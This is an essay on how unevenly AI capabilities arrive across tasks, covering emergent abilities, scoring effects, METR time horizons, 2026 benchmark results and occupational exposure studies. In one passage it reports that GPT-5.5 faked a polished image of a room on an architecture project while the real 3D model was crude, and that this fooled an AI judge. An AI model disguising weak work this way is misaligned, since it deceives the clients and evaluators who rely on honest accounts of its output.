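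The size of the gap is uncertain. Some of it reflects differences between model families, since Google's LaMDA needed more than four times as much compute as GPT-3 to do three-digit arithmetic. But the two Gopher abilities were still 38-fold apart within a single family. Developers also train only a few sizes of each model. OpenAI trained no version of GPT-3 between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), so abilities that seem to arrive together at 175 billion might have quite different thresholds. The list also leaves out tasks that no model could do yet, and including them would widen the spread. On dozens of tasks in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, even the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models did no better than chance.

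A model can beat guessing and still be useless, so these are not arrival dates in the sense used here. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) gives scores for three-digit addition of 1% with 6 billion parameters, 8% with 13 billion and 80% with 175 billion. Wei and colleagues date the ability to the 13-billion-parameter model.

The jump from 8% to 80% is also less abrupt than it looks, because the third model is 13 times larger than the second. In log-odds, the score rose by about 1.9 per doubling in size between the first two models and 1.0 between the last two, so progress seems to have been slowing even as the percentage score rose sharply.

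### All-or-nothing scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that most jumps come from how researchers score the answers. An arithmetic test usually gives no credit for a sum with one wrong digit. If a model gets each of L digits right with probability p, and errors are independent, then

chance of a fully correct answer = p^L

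The same formula applies to any job in which every step must succeed.

| Reliability per step | Success on 10 steps | Success on 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | Almost 0% |
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.5% | 95% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

If a model's reliability per step rises from 80% to 95%, its success rate on a ten-step task rises from 11% to 60%. Someone who saw only the final results might think the model had acquired a new ability, when it had steadily become more reliable at each step.

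Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether arithmetic ability appears suddenly in GPT-3 models. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the jumps turned into smooth improvement. With more test questions, they found that even the smallest model did slightly better than chance, so it had seemed to score zero only because there were too few questions. They also found that more than 92% of the claimed jumps in BIG-Bench appeared under two of its 39 main scoring methods. One requires an exact match, and the other gives credit for a multiple-choice question only if the model rates the right option as most likely.

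The formula also helps to distinguish how abruptly an ability appears from whether several abilities appear together. A hundred-step task needs 99.5% reliability per step to reach about the success rate that a ten-step task reaches at 95%. The failure rate per step therefore has to fall from 5% to 0.5%, which takes about 3.3 halvings. If developers halved it every year, the longer task would reach the same success rate about 3.3 years after the shorter one. Success on either task would take a little over four years to rise from 10% to 90%. Under this assumption, making a task longer delays the rise in success but hardly changes how long the rise takes.

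Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, replied that the all-or-nothing score is often what matters in practice. A payment to the wrong account is a failure even if only one digit of the account number was wrong. Partial credit is more appropriate when someone checks the work. In the MIT survey of workers, most answers that weren't good enough to use were still worth editing. The same model could therefore seem to improve gradually to a lawyer who corrects its drafts but suddenly to a firm that wants to use it unsupervised.

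Changing the scoring method doesn't remove every jump. Snell and colleagues still found jumps on MMLU and a common-sense test when they used a continuous measure, the probability that a model gave to the right answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review of research on how models work internally, concludes that scoring explains some but not all of the reported cases. Researchers have also seen sharp changes in continuous measures, in results on single examples and inside models during training. The review leaves open which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change in how a model works.

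*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, warns that averaging scores on easy and hard questions can also create an apparent threshold, even when models improve smoothly on each kind. It recommends looking at the two kinds separately before concluding that an ability has emerged. Krakauer and colleagues think the argument over suddenness is irrelevant because, in their view, emergence means that a system has formed new and simpler internal representations, which can happen gradually.

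### Many small jumps under a smooth curve

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) examines how particular abilities could change abruptly while models improve smoothly overall. Researchers usually measure overall performance by pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. Loss falls along a regular curve as developers use larger models and more data.

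The quantization model makes three assumptions. First, predicting text depends on a great many separate skills or pieces of knowledge, called quanta, and a model has either learned one or it hasn't. Second, models learn the most useful ones first. Third, usefulness falls off in a regular way, so that a few skills help with a large share of text and most help only rarely. If k is a skill's place in the order, then

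how often skill k is needed ∝ k^−(α+1)

where α is a positive number and ∝ means "is proportional to". Once a model has learned the first n skills, the loss it could still remove comes from all the skills it lacks. Adding up how often they are needed gives

removable loss ∝ n^−α

With α = 0.4, each doubling in the number of skills removes about 24% of the remaining loss. Each skill appears suddenly, but it reduces the loss so little that the total falls smoothly.

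Michaud and colleagues built an artificial example with 500 subtasks. In each, a small neural network had to determine whether three particular digits in a string of 100 zeros and ones added up to an odd or an even number. The network had to learn which digits mattered, and some subtasks came up much more often than others. On each subtask, it made no progress for a while and then improved quickly. It learned the common subtasks first, and its average loss followed the smooth curve the model predicts.

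Here, skills arrive one by one, but the smooth average hides this. If the training time for a skill is inversely proportional to how often it comes up, as Michaud and colleagues suggest, the tenth skill takes 25 times as long as the first, the hundredth about 630 times and the five-hundredth about 6,000 times. If developers increased training tenfold every year, the five-hundredth skill would arrive almost four years after the first.

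Whether those arrivals count as clustered depends on whether we weight skills equally or by how often they are needed. About 400 of the 500 skills would arrive in the final year, because each tenfold increase in training adds many more skills than the one before. But those 400 would be needed in only about 7% of cases, so users would have noticed most of the improvement years earlier. Neither weighting measures economic value, since a skill that is rare in text, such as reading a particular kind of scan, could be worth a great deal.

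Real language models fit the theory only partly. Michaud and colleagues measured how well models of different sizes predicted individual words and word fragments. Some predictions improved at one size, but most improved at several. If the theory is right, most predictions draw on many skills and improve gradually as models learn one skill after another. Most tasks probably need many skills too. If each new skill improves the result a little, performance should rise gradually. If a task fails when any skill is missing, a model can do it only after learning the last one, and at that point it can also do every other task for which that was the only missing skill.

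*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory can accurately predict how loss falls as models get larger, but usually underestimates the benefit of longer training. It proposes an alternative, the Domino model, in which the training time for a skill can be simply proportional to the skill's place in the order. The five-hundredth skill would then take 500 times as long as the first, rather than 6,000 times.

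### Chance in training

Most charts of emergent abilities show one training run at each model size, so a jump could partly be luck. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models hundreds of times, changing only the random numbers that set the starting point and the order of the data. They trained the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers.

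At many model sizes, the runs fell into two groups, those that had learned to add longer numbers and those that had not. As models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually. But the most common result, which a researcher with only one run would probably see, switched suddenly from failure to success. The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced the all-or-nothing score with a continuous one, so scoring didn't create the split.

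They found a similar split with a real language model, Qwen2.5, although they had to simulate separate training runs by erasing part of the model and retraining 80 copies on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. With 5% MMLU questions, most copies of the smaller version couldn't answer in the right format. With 10%, only some could, and above 20% they all could. A version three times larger succeeded consistently with 10%.

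Chance also affects when abilities arrive. An ability counts as having arrived once the best system has it, so one lucky training run is enough. If each run had a 20% chance of producing an ability, five independent runs would have a 67% chance of producing it at least once. With more developers, abilities should therefore arrive earlier and less erratically. If luck is independent from task to task, even equally hard tasks will have scattered arrival dates. Nobody knows how large this effect is in leading models, because training such a model hundreds of times would cost far too much.

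### Predicting a jump

Snell and colleagues tried to predict jumps in ability using models that still did no better than chance. Finetuning, or extra training on a task, lets a weaker model start to succeed at it, and with more finetuning data the model can be weaker still. They finetuned models with different amounts of data and recorded, for each amount, the pretraining loss at which models began to beat chance. They then extrapolated the trend down to the few examples that a user might put in a prompt.

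On four standard tests, this method predicted the loss at which ordinary models would start to improve, with an error of no more than 0.1 units. In some cases, it worked using only models trained with a quarter of the compute that the ability required. If compute grows twelvefold a year, a fourfold increase takes about seven months. The method requires examples to train on, so it can't predict an ability that nobody has thought to test.

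Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, looked inside models to study induction, the ability to continue a pattern from earlier in a text. For example, if "Mary Smith" has already appeared, a model with this ability predicts "Smith" when it next sees "Mary". Before a model can do this, it usually develops a component that keeps track of the previous word.

Howe trained 30 small models that differed only in their random starting points. The component appeared about 975 training steps, or 15% of the training run, before induction. Howe then tested the forecasting rule, unchanged, on new models. Induction appeared within the predicted range in all 10 runs with a wider model and in 9 of 10 with a different artificial language. A sharp fall in loss was just as good for ranking the runs, but it came only about 50 steps before induction, when the change was already under way.

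The warning sign could also be wrong. In a language where tracking the previous word was useful in itself, it gave a false alarm in all ten runs in which Howe had made induction impossible. Combining it with an early improvement in behaviour removed the false alarms. This shows that researchers can forecast an abrupt ability when they know what it is built from, but they know much less about what a model would need internally to manage a project or negotiate a lease.

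### Whether abilities jump together

The work on scoring, chance and forecasting follows one ability at a time, so it is evidence about whether abilities appear suddenly, but not about whether they appear together. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (2024) includes both in its definition of emergence, which requires several tasks to improve sharply at the same time because the model has learned a structure they all depend on.

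The best evidence that several tasks start to improve together comes from *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models of different sizes on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and gave them 12 tests. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size. On eight of the tests, including reading comprehension and general knowledge, scores improved from the start. On the other four, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved gradually.

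Those four tests were MMLU, a Chinese set of exam questions, a set of mathematics problems and its Chinese translation. Scores on the exams and the mathematics problems began to improve at the same point. The scoring method doesn't seem to explain this, at least for the exams, because the threshold remained when Du and colleagues measured the probability assigned to the right answer. Learning how to answer multiple-choice questions is also an unlikely explanation. The mathematics problems weren't multiple choice, and scores on one of the eight other tests, which had a similar format to the exams, improved from the start.

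Still, the four tests cover only two kinds of work, each in two languages. They began to improve together but may not become reliable together, because two tasks can start improving at the same loss and reach 99% success years apart if one improves more slowly. The other eight tests had no such threshold, so even these 12 tests did not all become possible at a single point.

Like the single ability in the Rasch model, loss can affect every task without making them all achievable at the same time. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) also say in *Small-Scale Experiments* that loss is a good guide to ability only when the training data stay the same. They cite earlier results in which models with equal loss had equal abilities even when their designs differed, and others in which as few as 39% of tasks improved predictably with scale. Leading developers change their data all the time, often to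 improve particular skills, and this can change when some abilities appear without affecting others.

Induction is probably the clearest example of an abrupt ability that helps with many tasks. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes a study of 34 models in which every model with more than one layer acquired induction suddenly, after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, or pieces of text, and at the same point became much better at using earlier text to predict what came next. This is very early in training, since Du and colleagues trained their larger models on up to 3 trillion tokens. Most of the abilities in the table from Wei and colleagues rely on examples in the prompt, so they probably depend on induction or something like it. Yet they appeared at very different amounts of compute, presumably because each also needed other skills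 that models learned later.

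## How far apart different kinds of work are

The abilities that models acquire early in training are a poor guide to when they could take over paid work. Comparing different kinds of work on one scale is more useful. METR did this in July 2025 with its time horizon measure, using nine existing data sources that ranged from competition mathematics to self-driving cars and running almost no new tests.

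### Estimating horizons from old scores

Calculating a time horizon normally requires a result for every system on every task, but most public leaderboards give only one overall percentage per system. METR therefore estimated how long a benchmark's tasks take people and found the horizon that would produce the published score. This assumed that the log-odds of success fall by 0.6 with each doubling of task length, as they do in METR's own software tests. Where a benchmark had separate scores for easy and hard tasks, METR could also estimate this rate of decline.

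One example is OSWorld, a test of simple tasks on a desktop computer. *Where's my ten minute AGI?* (Ho, 2025) reported that people took a median of 112 seconds per task and that the best AI system scored 42.5%. People completed only 72% of the tasks, and METR lengthens the human times to allow for this, which makes the typical task about 155 seconds long. A score of 42.5% is log-odds of −0.3, or half a doubling of task length short of an even chance. If every task were of typical length, the horizon would be 155 ÷ 2^0.5, or about 110 seconds.

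The human times are often rough estimates. Thomas Kwa timed himself on some mathematics questions, and based the times for programming problems on how long similar ones had taken him when preparing for job interviews. Such estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of two, but the differences METR found between kinds of work were much larger.

Software, mathematics and science questions had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, which were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for visual computer use, in which a system operates a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard, were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate. Tesla's self-driving software improved much more slowly, at about one doubling every 20 months. METR found no kind of work in which progress was clearly slower than exponential.

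### Turning gaps into years

A hundredfold gap between two horizons sounds enormous, but it is only about 6.6 doublings. How long it takes to close depends on how fast the lagging kind of work improves:

time to catch up = number of doublings × doubling time

This is the time needed to reach the leader's current level, and the leader will have improved further by then. The table uses three rates: METR's four-month doubling for software from 2024, its 196-day doubling for 2019 to 2025, and the rate for Tesla's cars.

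| Gap in horizon | Doublings | One doubling per 4 months | One doubling per 196 days | 0.6 doublings a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.3 | 1.1 years | 1.8 years | 5.5 years |
| 40 times | 5.3 | 1.8 years | 2.9 years | 8.9 years |
| 100 times | 6.6 | 2.2 years | 3.6 years | 11 years |
| 1,000 times | 10 | 3.3 years | 5.3 years | 17 years |

Differences in growth rates therefore matter more than the gaps. If two kinds of work improve equally fast, even a thousandfold gap puts one only a few years behind the other. But if one improves at three doublings a year and the other at 0.6, the gap grows about 4,000-fold in five years.

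The conversion also assumes that every doubling is equally hard, but in software, Nguyen and Fithian found doublings between two and 30 minutes unusually easy. If computer use is similar, progress could be fast through tasks that take a few minutes and then slow down.

### What happened to computer use

METR had hardly any data on work with very short horizons, so it couldn't tell whether such work would catch up or stagnate. Results from 2026 partly answer this question for computer use.

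On the short tasks, AI systems now do better than people did. Ho's forecast of scores above 85% by the end of 2025 was a little early. In August 2026, Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% and the best system of any kind at 90.2%.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on the short tasks but completed only 20.6% of the longer workflows in *OSWORLD 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026). The paper introduced 108 of these workflows, which take people a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the system has to file an expense claim by reading a guide to the claims website, finding the right amounts in a set of receipts, and checking them against emails and bank records. Partway through, a new email changes what it should claim.

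The two scores are more consistent than they look. Assuming METR's slope and typical task lengths, 83.5% on the short tasks implies a horizon of about 17 minutes, and 20.6% on the long tasks implies about 20 minutes. The close agreement is probably partly luck. Two slightly weaker models completed only 20% to 24% of the workflows that take people under 45 minutes. If those workflows take about half an hour on average, those scores imply a horizon closer to seven minutes.

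The time horizon for computer use rose from 110 seconds in May 2025 to between 7 and 20 minutes in June 2026, doubling every four to seven months. That roughly matched METR's trend, but computer use still trailed software, which had already reached about 12 hours in February 2026, 36 to 100 times as long. At one doubling every four months, computer use would need about another two years to reach 12 hours.

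Progress may have been faster since then. Steel.dev, which collects benchmark results, lists Claude Fable 5.1 as completing 41.7% of the workflows. That would put its horizon at a little over an hour, about three times Opus 4.8's. But Anthropic changed some of the tasks and the grading for this run, so the two results aren't directly comparable. It is also hard to tell how much the horizon on software tasks has grown over the same period, because METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

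The reasons for failure have also changed. In the original OSWorld experiments, more than three-quarters of the failures examined involved inaccurate mouse clicks. According to *OSWORLD 2.0*, the systems of 2026 handle clicking and coding well but forget constraints, miss information that arrives while they are working, guess instead of asking the user, and don't check the result. They spend less than 7% of their effort on recovering from and repairing mistakes. Nearly all office work requires keeping track of constraints and new information, asking when unsure, and checking results, so improvement in these skills could shorten the delay for many kinds of work at once. This gives some support to Cotra's suspicion that a few general weaknesses hold AI systems back.

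### Driving and robots

Self-driving is METR's clearest case of slow progress, but its data come from an unusual source. Tesla owners report how far their cars travel before a person has to take over, and METR converted these distances into driving time. If interventions happen at a constant rate, then

50% horizon = average time between interventions × 0.69

where 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. Owners may use the system mainly where they know it works, which would make the horizon look too long. METR also thought that Waymo was probably far ahead of Tesla, so the trend describes one company's product rather than the best available system.

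A 50% horizon is also of little use for deciding when a car can do without a driver. A car with a ten-hour horizon, which would be excellent by the standards of computer use, would still need help on about one in every 44 trips of 20 minutes. Reducing that to one trip in 10,000 would take nearly eight more doublings of the horizon, or 13 years at Tesla's rate. Driving seems to lag so far behind partly because people demand far more reliability from a car than from a draft report.

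The arrival date also depends on how broadly one defines the task. Waymo's cars provide driverless taxi service on ordinary streets in certain cities, but they can't yet drive everywhere a person can. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026) reported the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, in which its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The cars were giving more than half a million rides a week. Yet California had just barred them from freeways, after several drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic.

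In robotics, progress on simulated tasks has been rapid. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the model scored 64.9% on RoboDojo Sim, a simulated robotics test, compared with 27.6% for Fable 5.1. Progress on real-world tasks is harder to measure. METR put the horizon of an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, at about two minutes for making coffee with real equipment. That is roughly 145 times shorter than the software horizon of Opus 4.5, which came out soon afterwards. Closing that gap would take about 2.4 years if the physical horizon grew as fast as the software one, and 12 years if it grew as fast as the horizon for Tesla's self-driving cars. A single household task is not enough to tell which rate is closer to the true one.

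### Late-2026 scores side by side

By the end of 2026, the best scores on well-known tests ranged from about 40% to over 90%. Models had reached 94% by September on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, according to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped* (October 2026). FrontierCode 2.0, from the coding company Cognition, grades software changes on whether the software's maintainers would accept them. The Remote Labor Index gives AI systems real freelance projects. All the scores except the FrontierMath figure are from Anthropic's published results for Fable 5.2 in November.

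| Test | What the score counts | Score |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Problems answered correctly | 94% |
| OSWorld 2.1, without internet access | Partial credit on long computer workflows | 89.3% |
| RoboDojo Sim | Performance on simulated robotics tasks | 64.9% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Code good enough for maintainers to accept | 49.1% |
| Remote Labor Index | Projects done at least as well as by a paid professional | 41.3% |

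Each score depends on how hard the designers made the tasks, so these scores don't show that AI is twice as good at mathematics as at freelance work. Easier projects or harder theorems would have narrowed the gap. On the two versions of OSWorld, the same model scored 83.5% and 20.6% on the same kind of work, depending on how long the tasks were.

Scores also depend on the standard for success. Epoch AI explains that each workflow in OSWorld 2.0 has about 27 checkpoints, and that a system must pass all of them to complete the workflow. Opus 4.8 earned 54.8% of the partial credit but completed only 20.6% of the workflows. If its failures were scattered at random, it would have needed to pass about 94% of the checkpoints to complete that many. So its failures must be concentrated in certain workflows, much as GPT-5 succeeded every time on some software tasks and failed every time on others.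 A system that scores 89.3% with partial credit may therefore leave a good deal of work unfinished.

### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index covers more kinds of work than most benchmarks, including architecture, animation, audio, product design and data analysis. Human evaluators compare an AI system's work with a paid professional's work for the same brief. The score is the share of projects on which the AI system's work is at least as good.

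The best system scored 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Fable 5, less than eight months after the best score was still 2.5%. Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% in November 2026. The rise from 2.5% to 41.3% is a gain of 3.3 in log-odds in about a year, compared with 1.0 to 1.8 a year on METR's software tasks.

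Some of this gain came from better equipment. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that helped develop the index, began giving models over 30 professional applications and up to 24 hours per project. It also added a second AI agent that criticises the work until it has no more objections or the budget runs out. A company could use the same equipment, so the result is still real, but these changes can't be repeated every year.

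The center also tried to calculate a time horizon but couldn't, because AI systems were no less successful on projects that took people longer, and if anything were slightly more successful. They couldn't transcribe a piece of music, which is quick for a skilled professional, but in minutes they finished some digital art and coding projects that would have taken a person hours.

This finding matters for the dispute over the flat curve in the survey of workers by Mertens and colleagues. The AI systems in that survey only had to write short answers, which might have made long tasks artificially easy. On the Remote Labor Index, AI systems had to produce the finished work, and length still didn't predict success. The most likely reason is that the index mixes many kinds of work, and whether a project involves sound or code affects success so much that it hides any effect of length. If so, length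 could still be a good measure of difficulty within software but a poor one across the economy, and METR's gaps would capture only part of the spread in arrival dates.

### Is the unevenness shrinking?

People often call AI's abilities "jagged", meaning that a system can be far better than a person at one task and far worse at a similar one. They disagree about whether the jaggedness is temporary.

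In the comments on Ho's essay in 2025, one reader expected AI to improve more slowly on tests closer to economic output. Kwa predicted that such work would be harder by a constant factor but that AI would improve at a similar rate. Kwa's prediction has been more accurate so far. AI improved about as fast at computer use as at software, and scores on the Remote Labor Index, which is about as close to economic output as benchmarks get, rose faster than either prediction would suggest.

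In Anthropic's latest scores, the weaker areas also seem to be catching up. In log-odds, Fable 5.2's lead over Fable 5.1 was 1.6 in simulated robotics and 1.2 on freelance projects, the two tests in the list above on which Fable 5.1 did worst. The lead was 0.7 on FrontierCode 2.0 and 0.4 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions on which Fable 5.1 already scored 65.6%. But Anthropic chose which tests to publish. Some of the pattern could also be chance, because a test on which the old model happened to do unusually badly will tend to show a large improvement.

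If progress speeds up everywhere, tasks will also arrive closer together in time, even if some remain fifty times harder than others. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that METR's software horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, compared with every 196 days over the longer period. A fiftyfold gap takes three years to close at the slower rate and two at the faster one.

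However, the average can rise while performance becomes more uneven across kinds of work. When the best system completed 2.5% of the freelance projects, it was about equally bad at everything. At 41.3%, the best system could be moderately good at every kind of project, or excellent at web design and data analysis while still failing at music. In discussing forecasts, METR similarly noted that when AI will have automated a whole field depends on progress in the last skills to be automated, which an average doesn't show.

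Games are a precedent for long gaps between thresholds. Computers surpassed the best people at chess in 1997, at Go in 2016 and at poker between 2017 and 2019, although all three games have fixed rules and clear winners. Ho described a calculation by Tamay Besiroglu in which anyone who had measured AI by chess in the early 1990s would have given it a horizon of hours or days. Each of the winning programs played only one game, whereas a single model now produces all the scores in Anthropic's list. This is probably the best reason to expect shorter gaps this time. But the same model can still be years further ahead in one kind of work than in another, as computer use shows.

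### The work that nobody tests

All these comparisons leave out most of the economy. METR pointed out that the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States are management and nursing, and that benchmarks hardly test their main skills. Ho cited an estimate that only about 35% of the tasks in the US economy can be done remotely. GDPval, a test OpenAI published in 2025, includes nurses and managers among its 44 occupations, but it tests the documents and other files they produce, not how they calm a frightened patient or settle a quarrel between staff.

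One reason for the gap is that some work is more expensive to check. A computer can check the answer to a mathematics problem almost for free, whereas someone judging a freelance project may have to open a 3D model in the right program and inspect it as a client would. The Center for AI Safety tried to replace its human evaluators with an AI judge. The judge had matched them on earlier AI models, but it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects when people passed only 6.3%. On one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a polished picture of a room, and only someone who opened the 3D file would notice that the actual 3D model was crude.

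A computer can score the strategy video game Slay the Spire automatically, which also makes the game easy to practise. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that leading models had trouble beating it at first, but half a year later won more than nine runs in ten at its basic difficulty. Epoch AI's own work, such as designing graphics and planning research, has no automatic score. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that the best two models earned an average of 65% of the marks on this work, which was not enough to do the job.

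If a model has been trained for a particular test, its score can be misleading even about very similar work. *OpenComputer* (2026) tested computer use with a new set of tasks. One small specialised model that had scored 52.3% on OSWorld completed 5.7% of them, and another fell from 46.1% to 10.9%. The large general models held up much better, with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 completing 68.3%. For the leading systems, progress on OSWorld therefore seems to reflect real skill at short computer tasks. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) likewise found only a modest drop for Claude Opus 5, from 83.4% on OSWorld to 75.7% on a version that checks each stage of the work.

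Benchmark designers' choices about difficulty create another bias. According to METR, most designers, including METR itself, make tasks that models can't do yet but might manage in one or two years. This is sensible, because a test is useless for tracking progress while every system scores zero on it. Hardly anyone would build a benchmark of tasks that AI will first manage in 2045, since it would be no use for almost two decades. As a result, the benchmarks in use at any time tend to contain tasks that AI first manages within a few years of each other, however widely the arrival dates of other work are spread.

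## What occupational exposure studies say about timing

Economists who want to cover the whole economy, including jobs that no benchmark tests, usually rate descriptions of tasks instead of trying AI systems on them. They combine the ratings into an exposure score, an estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI could speed up or perform. Claims that AI will affect most jobs usually come from these scores, and people often take the scores to mean that it will affect those jobs all at once.

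### How an occupation gets its score

Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, took 19,265 tasks and 2,087 more general work activities from O\*NET. The test for each was whether a language model could at least halve the time a worker of average skill needs, without a loss of quality that the recipient would notice or care about. Raters chose between three main labels:

- E0: the model saves less than half the time, or the work needs hands or a lot of personal contact.
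- E1: a chatbot alone could halve the time, as with translating or summarising a document.
- E2: a chatbot alone couldn't, but software built on top of it could, for instance by searching a company's files.

People labelled all the activities and some of the tasks, and GPT-4 separately labelled every task. The human raters were the researchers and contractors who had reviewed OpenAI's models, so they knew the technology better than the occupations. The human raters and GPT-4 agreed 81% of the time on whether a task was E1, but they would have agreed about 75% of the time by chance, because each gave that label to only about 15% of tasks.

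A simplified version of an allergist's job shows how labels become a score. The label for prescribing comes from the instructions Eloundou and colleagues gave raters. The other labels are illustrative and follow the same rules.

| Task | Type | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examine patients | Core | E0 | Needs hands |
| Perform skin-prick tests | Core | E0 | Needs hands |
| Explain treatment in person | Core | E0 | Personal contact |
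| Write up consultation notes | Core | E1 | Turns text into text |
| Interpret results using patient records | Core | E2 | Software must search the records |
| Prescribe medication | Core | E2 | AI can suggest, but a person must decide |
| Write a journal article | Supplemental | E1 | Turns text into text |
| Keep up with new research | Supplemental | E2 | Needs recent facts |

If core tasks count double, the allergist's tasks have a total weight of 14, including 3 for E1 tasks and 5 for E2 tasks. Exposure is 21% (3 ÷ 14) if only E1 tasks count as exposed, and 57% (8 ÷ 14) if E2 tasks, which require added software, also count fully. Eloundou and colleagues' main measure gives E2 tasks half weight, which makes the allergist 39% exposed.

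On that measure, about 80% of US workers had at least 10% of their tasks exposed, and about 19% had at least half exposed. The 19% figure depends heavily on how the measure treats software.

| Weight given to added software | Share of tasks exposed (human raters) | Workers with at least half their tasks exposed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 3% |
| Half | 31% | 19% |
| Full | 47% | 49% |

From the top row to the bottom, the share of tasks roughly triples, but the share of workers rises sixteenfold. Many office jobs are just below the 50% threshold and cross it together once software is included. All-or-nothing scoring similarly made arithmetic seem to appear suddenly in language models. Steady progress across tasks could look like a sudden change across occupations simply because of the 50% threshold.

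### Why broad exposure doesn't mean simultaneous arrival

Eloundou and colleagues state that they do not predict when the technology will develop or how fast firms will adopt it. Their label E2 covers any task for which the software is easy to imagine. In their instructions, they apply it to both booking a restaurant table and negotiating a contract, though few people would expect AI to become reliable at both in the same year.

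A rough calculation shows how much the missing dates matter. Suppose, generously, that AI can do every exposed task, and that the dates when it becomes able to do each task follow a bell curve. A chatbot could then do 15% of tasks in 2023, and AI could do 47% once someone had built the necessary software. Those two points are about one standard deviation apart. If building the software took two years, AI would become able to do about two-thirds of all tasks within a four-year window. If it took ten years, the window would be about 20 years, and the ratings fit both cases equally well.

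Halving the time is also a different test from passing a capability threshold. Suppose a worker checks the AI's output and redoes the task from scratch whenever the output is bad. If p is the AI's success rate and c is the time spent checking, as a share of the usual time, then

time needed, as a share of the usual time = c + (1 − p)

This falls to one half when p = 0.5 + c. If checking takes 5% of the usual time, the AI must succeed 55% of the time, and if checking takes 40%, it must succeed 90% of the time. Two tasks can therefore both count as exposed at very different success rates, and both rates may be well below the 99% that unsupervised use might require.

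The ratings also apply to only one moment in AI development. Raters had to assume a model that could take in about 2,000 words and knew nothing from the past year, and neither limit has applied for a long time. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) found that policy analyses still use the 2023 scores and mostly ignore later methods.

Cost is also missing, and it can delay the use of a capability by decades. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can perform three-quarters of physical tasks in the US, though mostly in limited settings. They are cost-competitive with people for only 0.3% of job tasks, and if prices keep falling as they have, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%. Unlike most exposure indices, this one includes a rate of change. Robots have been mastering roughly 2% of the remaining physical work a year. At that pace, they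 would take another 34 years to become able to do half of what remains, so these capabilities would arrive at very different times.

### How earlier rankings fared

The most famous ranking, *The Future of Employment* (2013) by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University, gave only a loose date. It estimated that 47% of US jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. Frey and Osborne started from yes-or-no judgements of whether 70 occupations could be automated, then used a statistical model to extend these to the rest. The model sometimes contradicted the judgements. American Action Forum's *Understanding Job Loss Predictions From Artificial Intelligence* notes that restaurant servers were labelled "not automatable", but the model gave them a 94% chance of automation.

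Other researchers reached much lower figures. Oxford Martin School's *Automation and the future of work* mentions estimates of 9% from a group at Mannheim and 14% from the OECD. The Mannheim group modelled tasks rather than whole occupations, and few occupations consist entirely of tasks that machines can do.

Employment has followed the 2013 ranking only weakly. According to IndustryWeek, the number of insurance underwriters, rated at highest risk, grew by 16.4% from 2013 to 2021, while the number of recreational therapists, rated at lowest risk, fell by 8.9%. Across all occupations, the correlation between risk and job loss was 0.26, so the risk scores explained about 7% of the variation. *Assessing the employment impact of technological change and automation*, from the EU agency Cedefop, reports that occupations labelled fully automatable shrank by an average of only 2% in five years.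 The economists Coelli and Borland (2019) reviewed the 2013 study after six years and called its predictions "anything but accurate".

This is a fair verdict on a forecast of job losses, but employment is a poor test of capability. Demand for insurance, for example, could grow fast enough to keep underwriters busy even if software did half their work. It is better to compare the forecast with what AI later became able to do. Frey and Osborne expected creative and social skills to be hard to automate, yet ten years later writers and public relations specialists were among the occupations most exposed to language models, while dishwashers had no exposed tasks. Once Eloundou and colleagues took other measures into account, occupations with higher scores in Frey and Osborne's 2013 ranking were slightly less exposed to language models. Frey and Osborne seem to have misjudged the order in which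 AI would become able to do different kinds of work, as well as the dates.

The 2023 scores have done better at predicting where people use AI. In an analysis from March 2026, Anthropic found that Eloundou and colleagues had rated as exposed 97% of the tasks it had observed people doing with its model Claude. So the raters seldom missed work that AI could help with. It is harder to tell whether they rated too many tasks as exposed. For example, they rated authorising drug refills as fully exposed, but Anthropic has never observed Claude doing it.

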